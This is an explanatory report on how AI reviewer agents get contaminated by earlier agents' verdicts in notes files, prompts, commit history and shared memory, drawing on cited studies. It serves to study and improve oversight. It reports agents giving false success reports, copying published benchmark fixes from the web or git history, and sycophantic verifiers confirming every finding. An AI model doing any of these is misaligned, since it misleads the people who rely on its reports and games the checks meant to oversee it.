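# When an AI reviewer reads the earlier agent's conclusions: contamination through shared files and repositories

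## What a reviewer with file access does, and why earlier conclusions matter

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits files, runs commands and reports back. Developers often have a second agent check the first one's work before a person accepts it. The second agent usually gets access to the same files so that it can read the code. Those files may also hold the first agent's account of its work, including its opinion that the work is correct. If the second agent reads that opinion before forming its own, it may adopt it, which makes the check less reliable than it appears.

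In this report, the *generator* is the agent that produced the work, and the *reviewer* is the agent that judges it. A *prior conclusion* is any written statement by an earlier agent or reviewer about whether the work is correct, such as a note, a score or a commit message (the short description that developers save with each code change). *Exposure* happens when a prior conclusion reaches the reviewer before the reviewer gives a verdict.

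The problem also arises outside software. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) defines an autonomous research agent as a language-model-driven system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. A reviewer of such an agent's results can come across the agent's earlier write-ups in the same way.

The rest of this section uses an invented example. An online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one order. A generator investigates and finds that the payment code sends a second request when the network is slow. It adds a check for an earlier payment, runs the tests, and writes "root cause found, all tests pass" in a file called NOTES.md. The fix is wrong because the shop runs on several servers, and each server checks only its own list of payments. The tests all pass because they use a single server, but customers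 are still sometimes charged twice. The next morning, a reviewer starts a new session with the instruction to check the fix.

### How the note gets in front of the reviewer

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs a surrounding program to open files for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model answers with either a final message or a tool call, a request such as "list the files in this folder". The program carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds, within the limit set by the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

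Each new prompt in this loop contains all of the previous one, so a file that the reviewer has opened stays in its context for every later step. The file drops out only if the program replaces the history with a shorter summary, as Codex does when the prompt grows too long, and even then the summary may well keep the file's main point.

A new session, on the other hand, starts with a fresh context window and without the conversation from earlier sessions, according to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent. The agent still has access to the project's files, the terminal and the recent commit history. Because the earlier conversation is missing, people ask agents to write things down in files such as NOTES.md. Harvard's guide to working with agents in science advises having the agent keep a running list of what it has done and what remains, so that the next session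 can pick up the work.

The reviewer searches for the relevant code. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists two search tools: Glob, which finds files by name, and Grep, which finds files by their contents. By default, Grep returns only the paths of the matching files. A search for the function `charge_customer` might return the paths of the payment code, its tests, and NOTES.md. A note about a bug uses the same names as the code with the bug, so a search for the code tends to find the note too. The reviewer reasonably opens all three files, and so reads the earlier agent's conclusions.

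The reviewer can see the generator's verdict even sooner if it runs grep in the mode that returns matching lines. If the generator had written "root cause found in `charge_customer`, all tests pass" on one line, the search result would contain that verdict before the reviewer had opened any file.

### Why use a second agent at all

In a post on long-running software projects, an engineer at Anthropic reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Giving the judging to a separate agent helped, mainly because making a separate evaluator skeptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. But in early runs, the engineer still saw the evaluator find real problems, rationalize them as minor, and approve the work.

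A reviewer is usually said to help because it lacks the generator's history. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends a reviewer with a fresh context because a model can be biased toward code it has just written. It describes a reviewer that sees only the changed lines and the criteria it is given, not the reasoning behind the change. The course slides in UT Austin's *Models should verify each other* explain that a builder re-checking its own fix starts from its own theory of the bug, whereas a reviewer can start from the code. Both explanations come from practitioners, and neither page supports them with measurements.

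They also share the condition that the reviewer has not seen the generator's account. A fresh context guarantees this only at the start of the session. In the example, the reviewer gets the account in two tool calls, a search that lists NOTES.md and a request that opens it. It still has none of the generator's long conversation, but it now has the part most likely to matter, the theory of the bug and the claim that the fix works.

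### Evidence and conclusions in the same file

It would be easy to keep the generator's writing away from the reviewer if the reviewer had no use for it. But some of it is useful. Here is a fuller version of the invented note:

```
Bug: some customers pay twice for one order.
To reproduce: run test_double_charge with a 3-second network delay.
Output before the change: 2 payments, expected 1.
Change: charge_customer now looks for an earlier payment first.
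Root cause found, all tests pass.
```

To judge the fix, the reviewer needs the specification (no customer pays twice for an order), the code, the raw output of the commands that the generator ran, and tests that it can run again. The note contains part of the specification, steps for reproducing the bug and a line of output. It also says "Root cause found", which is a prior conclusion that the reviewer cannot use to check the fix. "All tests pass" falls between evidence and conclusion. The reviewer can run the tests instead of relying on the statement, but may also infer from it that the bug is gone, which the tests do not support.

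Good working habits produce files that mix evidence with conclusions. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, from the same course, teaches students to have each agent hand over a structured file. The sample file contains a status ("complete"), a claim about the cause of the problem, the file and line numbers that support the claim, and the commands the agent ran. This format works well for the next agent, but it gives a reviewer the pointers to the evidence in the same few lines as the verdict. According to the slides, when agents summarize one another's reports, the source links, qualifiers and open questions disappear first, and eventually only the conclusion remains.

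Sometimes the evidence is missing. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that the code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%. In *Best practices*, Anthropic advises having the agent show the test output and the command that produced it instead of asserting success.

Two projects explicitly separate evidence from earlier conclusions in their instructions to reviewing agents. *VADE* (2026), a system that builds test questions from professional sources, has an agent reproduce an analysis from a packet that contains the objective and the verified evidence but not the reference analysis or earlier models' attempts. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks for games, requires its review agent to rerun every figure that the construction side reports, because reported figures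 had disagreed with measured ones more than once.

One study suggests that models are bad at separating evidence from an earlier agent's claims when they read both. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave three models records of coding-agent runs and asked them to say what had happened in each run, quoting the passages behind their answers. A mechanical rule then labelled each passage by its author. Only 69%, 41% and 48% of the three models' citations rested on anything other than the agent's own narration, and the models overestimated these shares by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points respectively. The models had no working repository in which to test anything, so a reviewer that can rerun the code may do better. Still, a reviewer told to "ignore the agent's claims" has to be able to tell which passages are claims.

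### Anchoring and reasonable trust

*Anchoring* is shifting a judgment further towards a previously seen value or verdict than the evidence warrants. It is a fault because the shift is excessive, since people are often right to take colleagues' reports into account. If a careful engineer reports that a bridge is unsafe, for example, the report deserves some weight.

How much weight a report deserves depends on how much more often its author would write it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose the generator gets 20% of its fixes wrong, and writes "all tests pass" after 95% of its correct fixes and 90% of its wrong ones (invented numbers again). Out of 1,000 fixes, the note then accompanies 760 correct ones and 180 wrong ones. The chance that a fix with the note is wrong is therefore 180 in 940, or about 19%, barely below the original 20%. A reviewer that reads the note and lowers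 its estimate to 5% has anchored on the note.

Real reports by coding agents do not seem to deserve much trust when they announce success. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. In one session that they describe, a user's database was missing some tables. The agent added code to create them and announced that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every one of the database commands, because each chunk of commands began with a comment. (An unsupported claim somewhere in a report does not mean that the work itself is wrong, so the 37% is not an error rate for fixes.)

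In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents extend a software feature in stages without any outside test results. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. A note from such an agent could faithfully describe what it had seen and still be wrong, like the one in the double-payment example.

Admissions of failure look more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, nine of the builders' final reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. The numbers are small, but they fit common sense. A reviewer should give much more weight to "I did not test this with several servers" than to "all tests pass".

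All this makes anchoring hard to identify in a single review. A reviewer that reads the note and approves the fix may have anchored, or it may have given the note the little weight it deserved and been convinced by the code. Experimenters get around this by inserting a *cue*, a made-up prior conclusion, and comparing the verdicts with and without it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) use a cue with no bearing on the correct verdict, so they can attribute a shift to the cue alone. Some trust in the cue may still be reasonable, because the reviewer can't know that it is uninformative. That trust is harder to justify when the reviewer has already gathered decisive evidence of its own and then goes against that evidence.

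### What exposure costs

A second judge's agreement is evidence because that judge could have disagreed. Suppose a *blinded* reviewer, which sees no prior conclusion until it has recorded its verdict, checks the same 1,000 fixes, 200 of which are wrong. If it misses 30% of the errors and, for simplicity, approves every correct fix, it approves 860 fixes, 60 of which are wrong. An approved fix therefore has about a 7% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% before review.

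A reviewer that always agrees with the note approves all 1,000, and the chance of an error is still 20%. Treating "the generator found the root cause, and the reviewer agrees" as two opinions is then *double counting*, because the second opinion is a copy of the first. *Sequential subagents* gives a similar rule of thumb that if the second agent sees the same story and does the same work, its chance of finding something independently approaches zero. Whoever receives the verdict can't tell a copied approval from an independent one by looking at it.

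Most exposed reviewers will fall between these extremes. Let *m* be the share of errors that a blinded reviewer misses, *e* the share of reviews with exposure, and *f* the share of correct rejections that exposure turns into approvals. Then

miss rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *e* × *f*

If *m* is 30%, half of all reviews are exposed, and exposure reverses 20% of correct rejections, the miss rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.37. Since the generator errs in 20% of cases, undetected errors rise from 6.0% of all cases to 7.4%. In the batch of 1,000, the blinded reviewer would have rejected 140 wrong fixes. If 70 of those reviews are exposed, 14 rejections are reversed, so 74 wrong fixes get through instead of 60.

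The formula assumes that exposure is equally common whether or not the reviewer would have caught the error, and that a note never helps. But a note could help by identifying a case that nobody tested. The formula also ignores the opposite mistake, in which a pessimistic note leads the reviewer to reject good work. And two models with similar training may miss the same errors without any exposure, which would make *m* larger.

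Even so, it shows how much the result depends on quantities that have to be measured. If reviewers open such notes in only 5% of cases, undetected errors rise from 6.0% to 6.1%, which hardly matters. If they always open them and *f* is 40%, undetected errors almost double, to 11.6%. That value of *f* is plausible, since Brown and colleagues saw a cue overturn up to 40% of correct verdicts, though their cue claimed an expert's authority and a notes file usually does not.

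So a case for worrying about contamination, and for doing something about it, has to establish a chain of four facts:

1. A note with a prior conclusion exists where the reviewer can reach it.
2. The reviewer opens it before giving a verdict.
3. The verdict shifts as a result.
4. Some control, such as moving the notes out of the reviewer's reach, prevents the shift.

Evidence for one link does not carry over to the next. An experimenter who puts the note directly in the prompt sets *e* to 100% by design. This can teach the experimenter a lot about *f*, but nothing about how often a reviewer searching on its own would find NOTES.md.

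## How reviewers reach earlier notes: evidence from system designs and agent logs

In the double-payment example, the reviewer came across NOTES.md because it searched for a function name. Published system designs document several other *contamination paths*, or routes by which a prior conclusion reaches the reviewer. The paths differ mainly in whether the reviewer has a choice about seeing the conclusion. If the surrounding program puts it in the prompt, every review is exposed and *e* in the formula above is 100%, but if it sits in a file or a commit, *e* depends on what the reviewer happens to look for.

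### Text that the reviewer is handed

Earlier notes reach the reviewer most directly through the review prompt. CleverAgents, a project that develops software with a team of agents, publishes the configuration of the reviewer that makes the last check on each piece of work. The reviewer receives the task description, the relevant parts of the specification, the changed lines, the implementer's report of what it did, a summary of the tests, and a log of earlier attempts if there were any. Its instructions state that the automated checks have already passed and that it should not repeat them, and its permissions don't let it run tests. In the double-payment example, this reviewer would start from "root cause found, all tests pass" and could check that only by reading.

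Sharing notes about failed attempts is useful because the reviewer can look harder at those areas, as CleverAgents tells it to do. Summaries of success are riskier to pass on. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a linter (a program that looks for likely mistakes in code), cut its output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That output shows only that the linter finished, and a reviewer that gets the summary without it can't see that the summary claims more.

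Some designers give the reviewer the agent's account of its work and tell the reviewer to discount it. The verification prompt in *OneDayAgent* (2026), a framework for long autonomous tasks, contains the agent's summary report, then the files it produced, then an instruction to focus on the files. The model therefore has the summary in its context before it reaches the instruction. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) goes further by initially giving its verifier only the agent's final response and some metadata. The verifier has to look up the full record of the run and the resulting files with read-only tools, and its instructions forbid marking a criterion as met just because the agent claimed success. But the verifier still always sees the final response, where an agent usually announces success.

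A prompt can also give the path to a file instead of including its text. CleverAgents lists the specification and the contribution guide as required reading, so the reviewer has to open both files itself. Neither file should contain a verdict on the work. If a team added a handoff report to such a list, the reviewer would see the earlier agent's conclusions in nearly every review.

An earlier agent's conclusions can also reach reviewers less visibly, through instruction files that load automatically. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a service in which several agents examine each *pull request*, a proposed set of changes. The service reads the general project instructions in the repository's CLAUDE.md as context, and pastes the review instructions in REVIEW.md into every reviewing agent's system prompt as the highest-priority block. The files are meant for rules such as "new API routes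 must have an integration test". But a coding agent with write access can also add a claim like "charge_customer is now safe against duplicate payments", which would then reach every reviewer.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, report that one company's agent starts each task by writing an AGENTS.md file, a common name for a file of agent instructions. In several trials, the agent downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers changed the scores of those trials to zero. The agent saved the solution for its own later use, but an earlier agent's verdict could reach a reviewer the same way.

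The place where the text appears also matters. Brown and colleagues found that a cue in the system prompt, or in a message at the end, moved a judge about twice as much as the same cue in the middle of the record under review. So a claim in REVIEW.md may well do more damage than the same claim in NOTES.md. (REVIEW.md at least can't pull in a notes file by reference, because the service pastes its text without following links to other files.)

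Shared memory works much like an instruction file that the agents write for themselves. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store one user's interactions and reuse them for others. In its example, a user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this and later gives a wrong answer to another user who meant the calendar year. Across three datasets, harmless-looking entries like this changed the result in 57% to 71% of later runs. The experimenters chose entries that would cause errors if reused and paired them with related tasks that the agent otherwise got right. The figures show how strongly a stored entry can affect a later task, but they don't measure how often harmful entries occur. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and they answered questions instead of reviewing work.

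A pull request includes a description by its author, so an agent's pull request contains the agent's own account of its work. Often no person reads that account critically. According to *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026), most pull requests by agents get no review, and other agents are often the only reviewers of the rest.

Earlier review comments also stay attached to the pull request. Teams can set Anthropic's service to repeat the review after every change, and the new run closes an old comment thread once the developer has fixed the problem. Some part of the system therefore has to compare the new code with the old findings. The documentation also suggests a rule that suppresses minor comments after the first review, which requires the system to detect that an earlier review took place. The agents may still not read the old comments before looking for new problems, since a separate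 step could make the comparison.

Old comments can also spread beyond their own pull request. In Inspect Evals, a repository of AI evaluations hosted by the UK government, agents periodically condense pull requests, issues and review comments into a shared knowledge base. A reviewer that consulted it would see summaries of earlier judgments, probably without the evidence behind them.

### Text that the reviewer can find

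The post on long-running projects mentioned earlier, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes the best-documented case of agents passing work through files. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator then builds the application in stages, and an evaluator tests each stage by clicking through the running application in a browser. The evaluator grades the result on criteria such as functionality and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the stage fails and the generator gets detailed feedback.

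Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify success. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". One agent writes a file, and the other reads it and answers in the same file or a new one. The contract for one stage of a game-making program had 27 criteria.

The engineer says the contract exists because the specification is deliberately vague. The planner leaves out technical details because a mistake in them would carry over into everything built on them, so the agents need a step that turns general aims into something testable. According to the post, the contract kept the work faithful to the specification without settling the implementation too early. The post doesn't give a separate reason for using files instead of, say, messages.

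The contract is fairly harmless, since the agents write it before the code exists and it can't contain a claim that the code works. But it gives the generator some influence over how its work is tested. In the double-payment example, a generator that had thought of only one server would propose tests with one server, and the evaluator would have to notice the gap.

A more obvious risk is that the generator is also told to evaluate its own work at the end of each stage, before handing it over. Reading that self-evaluation could influence the evaluator, but the post doesn't say whether the evaluator reads it. This evaluator is also better placed than most to resist such influence, because it operates the finished application itself.

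Progress logs are more likely to contain verdicts, because their purpose is to record what works. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic design, describes a first session that sets up a progress file and a list of required features, often more than 200. AI Engineer (2026), a conference page on the same design, adds that the setup includes flags for whether each feature passes its tests. Such a flag gives a prior conclusion in one word, without evidence. The summary also describes a failure in which later agents see the existing progress and wrongly declare the whole project finished. Those agents were supposed to continue the work, not review it, but they still had to judge whether it was complete, as a reviewer would.

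In research projects, old result files can mislead a reviewer even if they contain no verdict. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a benchmark whose judges audit papers by research agents and can inspect all the files from each run. In a hand-labelled sample, about four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for a number in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. A reviewer that finds a reported figure in an old log could easily take that as confirmation.

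Commit messages are harder to avoid than notes files because agents use a project's history to find their way around. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) recorded which commands Claude Code ran in Git, the program that stores a project's history, while tracing known bugs to the changes that introduced them. In 234 of 237 runs, the first explicit Git request was `git log`, which lists past commits. In 129 runs (54%), that request returned only the messages' subject lines, without any code, so the agent saw descriptions of the changes before the changes themselves. These shares probably overstate what a reviewer would do, because tracing a bug's origin requires the history and reviewing a fix may not.

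Deleting a note doesn't remove it from the Git history, which an agent can reach in many ways. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, tries to keep agents away from a project's past by permitting only `git status` and `git diff` on current changes. It explicitly forbids about twenty other Git commands, direct inspection of the folder where Git keeps its data, and copies of the project in package caches or other folders.

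Reviewers can also reach earlier notes through files left in a shared working environment, which is the path designers are least likely to have intended. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the Git history from previous trials. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found the answer to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. A reviewer that starts in the generator's old container (an isolated environment for running programs) could likewise find logs, temporary files and half-finished reports. Neither organization says how often such cases occur.

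### What read-only permissions leave open

Developers often make a reviewer "read-only" so that it can't alter the work it is judging. The CleverAgents configuration shows what this covers. It denies file edits and blocks shell commands by default, then allows `cat`, `find`, `ls`, `grep`, `head`, `tail`, `git diff`, `git log` and `git show`, with any arguments. In the double-payment project, those permissions would allow commands like these (the commit number and the folder names are invented):

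```
grep -rn "charge_customer" .     matching lines, including any in NOTES.md
find . -name "*.md"              every notes file in the project
git log --all                    commit messages, including other branches
git show a1b2c3:NOTES.md         an old version of the note, even if deleted
cat ../attempt-1/report.md       a report from a neighboring folder
```

CleverAgents requires the reviewer to run all commands in a given working directory, but as the last line shows, a command run there can still name a file elsewhere. Only an additional restriction, such as a container without the other folders, would prevent this. The permissions may not guarantee read-only access either, because `find` has an option that runs other programs.

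Limiting what a reviewer may report doesn't keep it from reading earlier notes either. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), four review agents are told to report only problems that the pull request introduces or exposes, but their tools let them read and search the whole project, both before and after the change. If a generator deleted its notes as part of the pull request, the agents could still find them in the earlier version. The instructions in *GameLogicBench* do tell the review agent not to read the construction notes, but such a rule works only if the agent follows it.

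### How often agents use answers within reach

Researchers have searched the logs of benchmark runs to find out what agents actually open, rather than what their permissions allow. In these runs, an agent sometimes comes across the answer to its task. CAISI calls this *solution contamination*, and in November 2025 it published the cases it had found in its own past evaluations.

On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, CAISI found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, one for the older o3, and none for the other models. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real past bugs in open-source software, o3 looked up a newer version of the code and used it in 2 of 498 tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4 sometimes viewed later commits in the project's history, but never the one with the official fix. CAISI warns that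 its search may have missed cases. These figures include only successes, and CAISI reports that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring exposure in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three Perplexity search agents on public question sets and checked whether the agents' sources included a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

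| Question set | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 84 of 2,500 (3.4%) | 86 of 2,497 (3.4%) | 80 of 2,379 (3.4%) |
| SimpleQA | 52 of 4,326 (1.2%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.1%) | 43 of 4,326 (1.0%) |
| GPQA | 42 of 1,792 (2.3%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.9%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.2%) |

When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. In one log, the agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one it had found, and gave the one it had found. But the rates depend heavily on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

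These low figures come from 2025, and newer models can behave very differently. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain had a model examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of real bugs. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's Git history for the future commit that fixed the bug and extracted the change. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The same restrictions lowered the older Opus 4.6's score by less than one point. OpenAI's models didn't show the same rise, and how often agents did this also depended on the prompt.

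The 9% is probably the most relevant of these numbers for reviewers, because the answer was in the repository itself and the agent had to look for it. But an agent that opens an answer doesn't necessarily need it. In a correction to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that its agents reached unintended solutions to 11 questions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. After the company removed the leaks and reran the questions, the agents still got 8 right.

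All of these agents were solving tasks, not reviewing someone else's solution, and reviewers may be more or less likely than solvers to read what an earlier agent left behind. A stuck solver has a strong incentive to hunt for the answer, whereas a reviewer can always give some verdict without one. But a solver may have to go out of its way to find a leaked fix, while a reviewer comes across notes about the code during ordinary reading and often has no instruction to avoid them. Leaked benchmark answers are also normally correct, and a generator's notes may not be. The logs show that agents search widely and use what they find, but they can't be used to estimate *e*.

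### The missing rate for reviewers

No published study appears to have measured how often reviewers with file access open an earlier agent's notes before giving a verdict. The nearest work gives reviewers the earlier agent's text on purpose. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, had review agents examine 339 pieces of code by other agents, with and without the full record of how each agent had worked, including its claims of completion. Access to the record raised the average share of the 882 known problems that reviewers found from 23.0% to 25.9%, though it helped in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. This measure doesn't show whether the claims of completion also led reviewers to approve bad code.

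One of their cases shows how an earlier agent's claim can help a reviewer. A coding agent had to extend a Python library that converts data into typed objects, and wrote that its new method would still apply developers' custom conversion rules. The reviewer tested this by registering a rule that always returns 999 and running the new method on an input of "1". The method returned 1, so the claim was false. The reviewer found the bug because it had read the claim and could run the code.

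## Reported cases in which a review was not independent, or could not be shown to be

Nobody has measured how often reviewers open earlier notes, but a few researchers have reported, mostly in appendices and limitations sections, that their own reviews went wrong in this way. In two of these cases, the reviewer could have read the answer key for a test rather than an earlier agent's conclusions. A reviewer can reach an answer key in the same ways, and the possibility that it did makes its verdict doubtful for the same reason.

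### A prompt that withheld the result and named files that stated it

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measures how many errors AI auditors catch in code, research results and data. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, designed and ran the studies and wrote the reports under Dong's direction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reviewed each report. It could read the raw records, and its task was to rerun the analysis, recompute the intervals and check every sentence against the records. If it refused a report, Claude repaired it and sent it back. Reports needed between 3 and 21 rounds to pass.

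The prompts for all these reviews stated the claimed result before the reviewer began. Dong tried to find out how this had affected the reviews by giving the reviewer a report that had passed in its sixth round and had not changed since. The new prompt contained no figures or earlier verdicts and asked for an independent computation first. But it also listed files that the reviewer had to treat as binding, and two of them contained the figures. One was the result's entry in the project's ledger of claims, which also revealed the earlier verdict, because a claim enters the ledger only after its report has passed review.

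The new review agreed with the earlier one, and Dong concludes that this agreement establishes nothing. A figure copied from the ledger looks the same as one the reviewer computed, so treating the agreement as a second opinion may count the first result twice. Suppose that an independent recomputation matches a correct figure 95% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time (invented numbers). Agreement is then 19 times as likely when the figure is right as when it is wrong. Now suppose there is an even chance that the reviewer took the figure from the file, in which case it agrees 95% of the time whether the figure is right or not. The overall chance that it agrees with a wrong figure rises to 50%, and agreement is only 1.9 times as likely when the figure is right. The real chance that GPT-6 Astra copied is unknown, so we can't tell how strongly its agreement supports the figure.

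Reading the expected answer can explain a reviewer's agreement but not its objections. The new review returned six substantive findings that the six earlier rounds had missed. The report compared errors that the auditors had missed with errors they had caught, to see whether the missed ones more often involved an ambiguous specification. The reviewer noticed that the report defined "caught" differently for the two groups. With a single definition, the gap between them was 23.3 percentage points instead of 19.8. The reviewer also noticed that the report gave the number of changed labels as 71, but the data contained 67, and that the rating sheet displayed at most three failing inputs per entry, although 81 of its 121 entries had more on record.

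This single review doesn't show that leaving the figures out of the prompt led to these findings, because Dong ran no seventh round with the old kind of prompt for comparison. Such a round might well have found new problems too. In all the studies, the second-to-last round still turned up something substantive, so a report that had passed probably still contained errors. Dong treats the episode as a reason to test blinding properly.

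In later reviews, the first prompt again left out the conclusions, but the report stayed on the list of files, with an instruction to derive the result before reading it. Dong says this request does not blind the reviewer. The reviewer has to open the report at some point to check its sentences, and only the instruction keeps it from doing so too early. Even a reviewer that follows the instruction could search the project for the analysis code and get back lines from the report, just as the search for `charge_customer` led to NOTES.md.

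Deriving a result also involves choices, such as which cases to count and which definition to apply. A reviewer that gets 67 and then reads the earlier agent's 71 can look for a way of counting that gives 71. Nobody will see that its answer changed unless the first one was recorded.

The same paper describes a smaller leak. Two models classified the errors that the auditors had missed, using rating sheets that contained identifiers and a sheet name the raters should not have seen. Dong repeated the rating without these details and the result held, which suggests that they had not produced it. But one of the two raters was the agent that ran the studies. It had written the rating instructions and already knew the earlier labels, so it was not a blind rater even with the details removed.

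Another study suggests that a reviewer can catch an error despite a clean check result in its prompt, if it can do the calculation itself. An auditor read small packages of research results, and its prompt included the output of automated checks on the same package, so Dong doesn't credit the auditor alone for catching the 49 faults that the checks had already flagged. In 25 other packages, the experimenters had put the same wrong value in every file, and the checks found nothing wrong because they only compared files with each other. The auditor read each of these packages four times and flagged 23 of the 25 at least once, usually because it had worked out the value from the code. However, the packages were small, and the clean result meant only that the files agreed, which is a weaker claim than "root cause found".

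### Answer keys within reach

The auditors in those studies run on a system that Dong and Chen (2026), in *CrossAudit*, had described a few months earlier. A model from a different company than the generator's checks each piece of research against a written rulebook. It is supposed to see only the files that the generator has committed to the repository, and never the generator's prompts or reasoning. The authors call this isolation a precaution, and say that they haven't shown it to work. (A committed file can of course be a notes file.)

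Dong and Chen planned a "sealed" trial to test such auditors. A program generated 30 small research packages, 10 of them clean and 20 with a total of 43 planted defects. When Dong and Chen registered the trial, they published a SHA-256 digest of the answer key, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Anyone could later recompute it to confirm that nobody had altered the key. But the key itself was readable in the public repository from the same commit onward, because the rule they had written to exclude it had the wrong path. Even without the file, anyone could have rebuilt the key by running the program, which was also public.

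A model from a second company found this when it audited the repository. It also found that the trial's best score depended on a scoring change made after the results were in. The Claude auditors caught 38 of the 43 defects under the original scoring and all 43 under the changed scoring. Dong and Chen accepted the findings and withdrew the claim that the trial was blinded. They still claim that each Claude auditor started with a fresh context, but acknowledge that their records can't verify even that.

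Nobody knows whether any auditor opened the key. GPT-5.1 blocked all 30 packages, including the 10 clean ones, which suggests it wasn't working from the key, since it would then have had no reason to block the clean ones. The Claude auditors blocked all 20 defective packages and none of the clean ones, which could mean either that they were very good auditors or that they had read the key.

Dong and Chen now call all the figures exploratory and draw no conclusions about detection rates. They still maintain that the models caught at least 21 defects that the automated checks had missed, and that the two auditors interpreted the same rulebook differently. The first claim is the weaker one because it still assumes that the auditors hadn't seen the key. The disagreement behind the second claim was mainly about a rule that every number in a results file needs a source. GPT-5.1 applied the rule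 literally to numbers that the Claude auditors let pass, and seeing the key would not have led it to do that.

The doubt is harder to resolve in *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026), because nobody recorded which directory GPT-5.4 was working in. The study compared ten ways of reviewing 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two of the ten used GPT-5.4 running in Codex, which can read the files in its working directory. If that directory was the project's main folder, the list of planted errors may have been in it. No finding by GPT-5.4 mentions the list or any of its identifiers, but Song points out that this doesn't rule out access, and a reviewer that had read the list would have little reason to cite it.

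GPT-5.4 found slightly under 40% of the planted errors per session, so it can't have been copying the list in most sessions. The generator's own model, reviewing in a fresh session, found 27%. If a session with access to the answers finds every error and all other sessions find 27%, copying in about one session in six would account for the whole difference. This is only a rough bound, but it shows that a small amount of undetected access can spoil a comparison between reviewers.

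Song also checked the records of all 900 review sessions before analyzing them. The 540 sessions with other companies' models each had a recorded model name, duration and timestamp. For the 360 reviews by the generator's own model, the session that launched them had copied their findings into structured files, and neither the raw output nor the prompts the reviewers received had survived. In one run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run because he couldn't confirm that a reviewer had written those descriptions, and treats the remaining runs of these reviews as unverified. The surviving records don't establish that the reviewers wrote the text on file, let alone what they had read.

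### A verifier and a director that confirmed everything

Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), deliberately exposed reviewers to prior conclusions. In its pilot experiment, the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, played three roles in sequence. A "worker" reviewed an item and listed its findings. A "verifier" saw each finding together with the worker's reasoning and either confirmed or rejected it. A "director" then accepted or rejected whatever the verifier had confirmed. The later stages were meant to filter out the worker's mistakes.

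The worker produced 15 findings on three items (a program, a tutorial and a presentation script). The verifier confirmed all 15 with medium or high confidence, and the director accepted them all. The F1 score was therefore 0.329 whether the review had one, two or three stages. (F1 combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and ranges from 0 to 1.) Song attributes the result to sycophancy, since the verifier wrote detailed justifications even for debatable findings. Song concludes that effective review by language models requires withholding earlier conclusions from each stage.

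The pilot is much too small to support that conclusion. A verifier that rejects 18% of findings on average would still confirm 15 in a row about 5% of the time. The director's 15 acceptances add little evidence, because the director had seen the verifier's confirmations.

It is also unclear how many findings deserved rejection. Each item contained five planted errors, so an F1 of 0.329 means that only about 5 of the 15 findings matched one. By that measure, a verifier that raised no objections looks far too agreeable. But the items may also contain real defects that nobody planted, and the scoring counts a correct report of such a defect as a false alarm.

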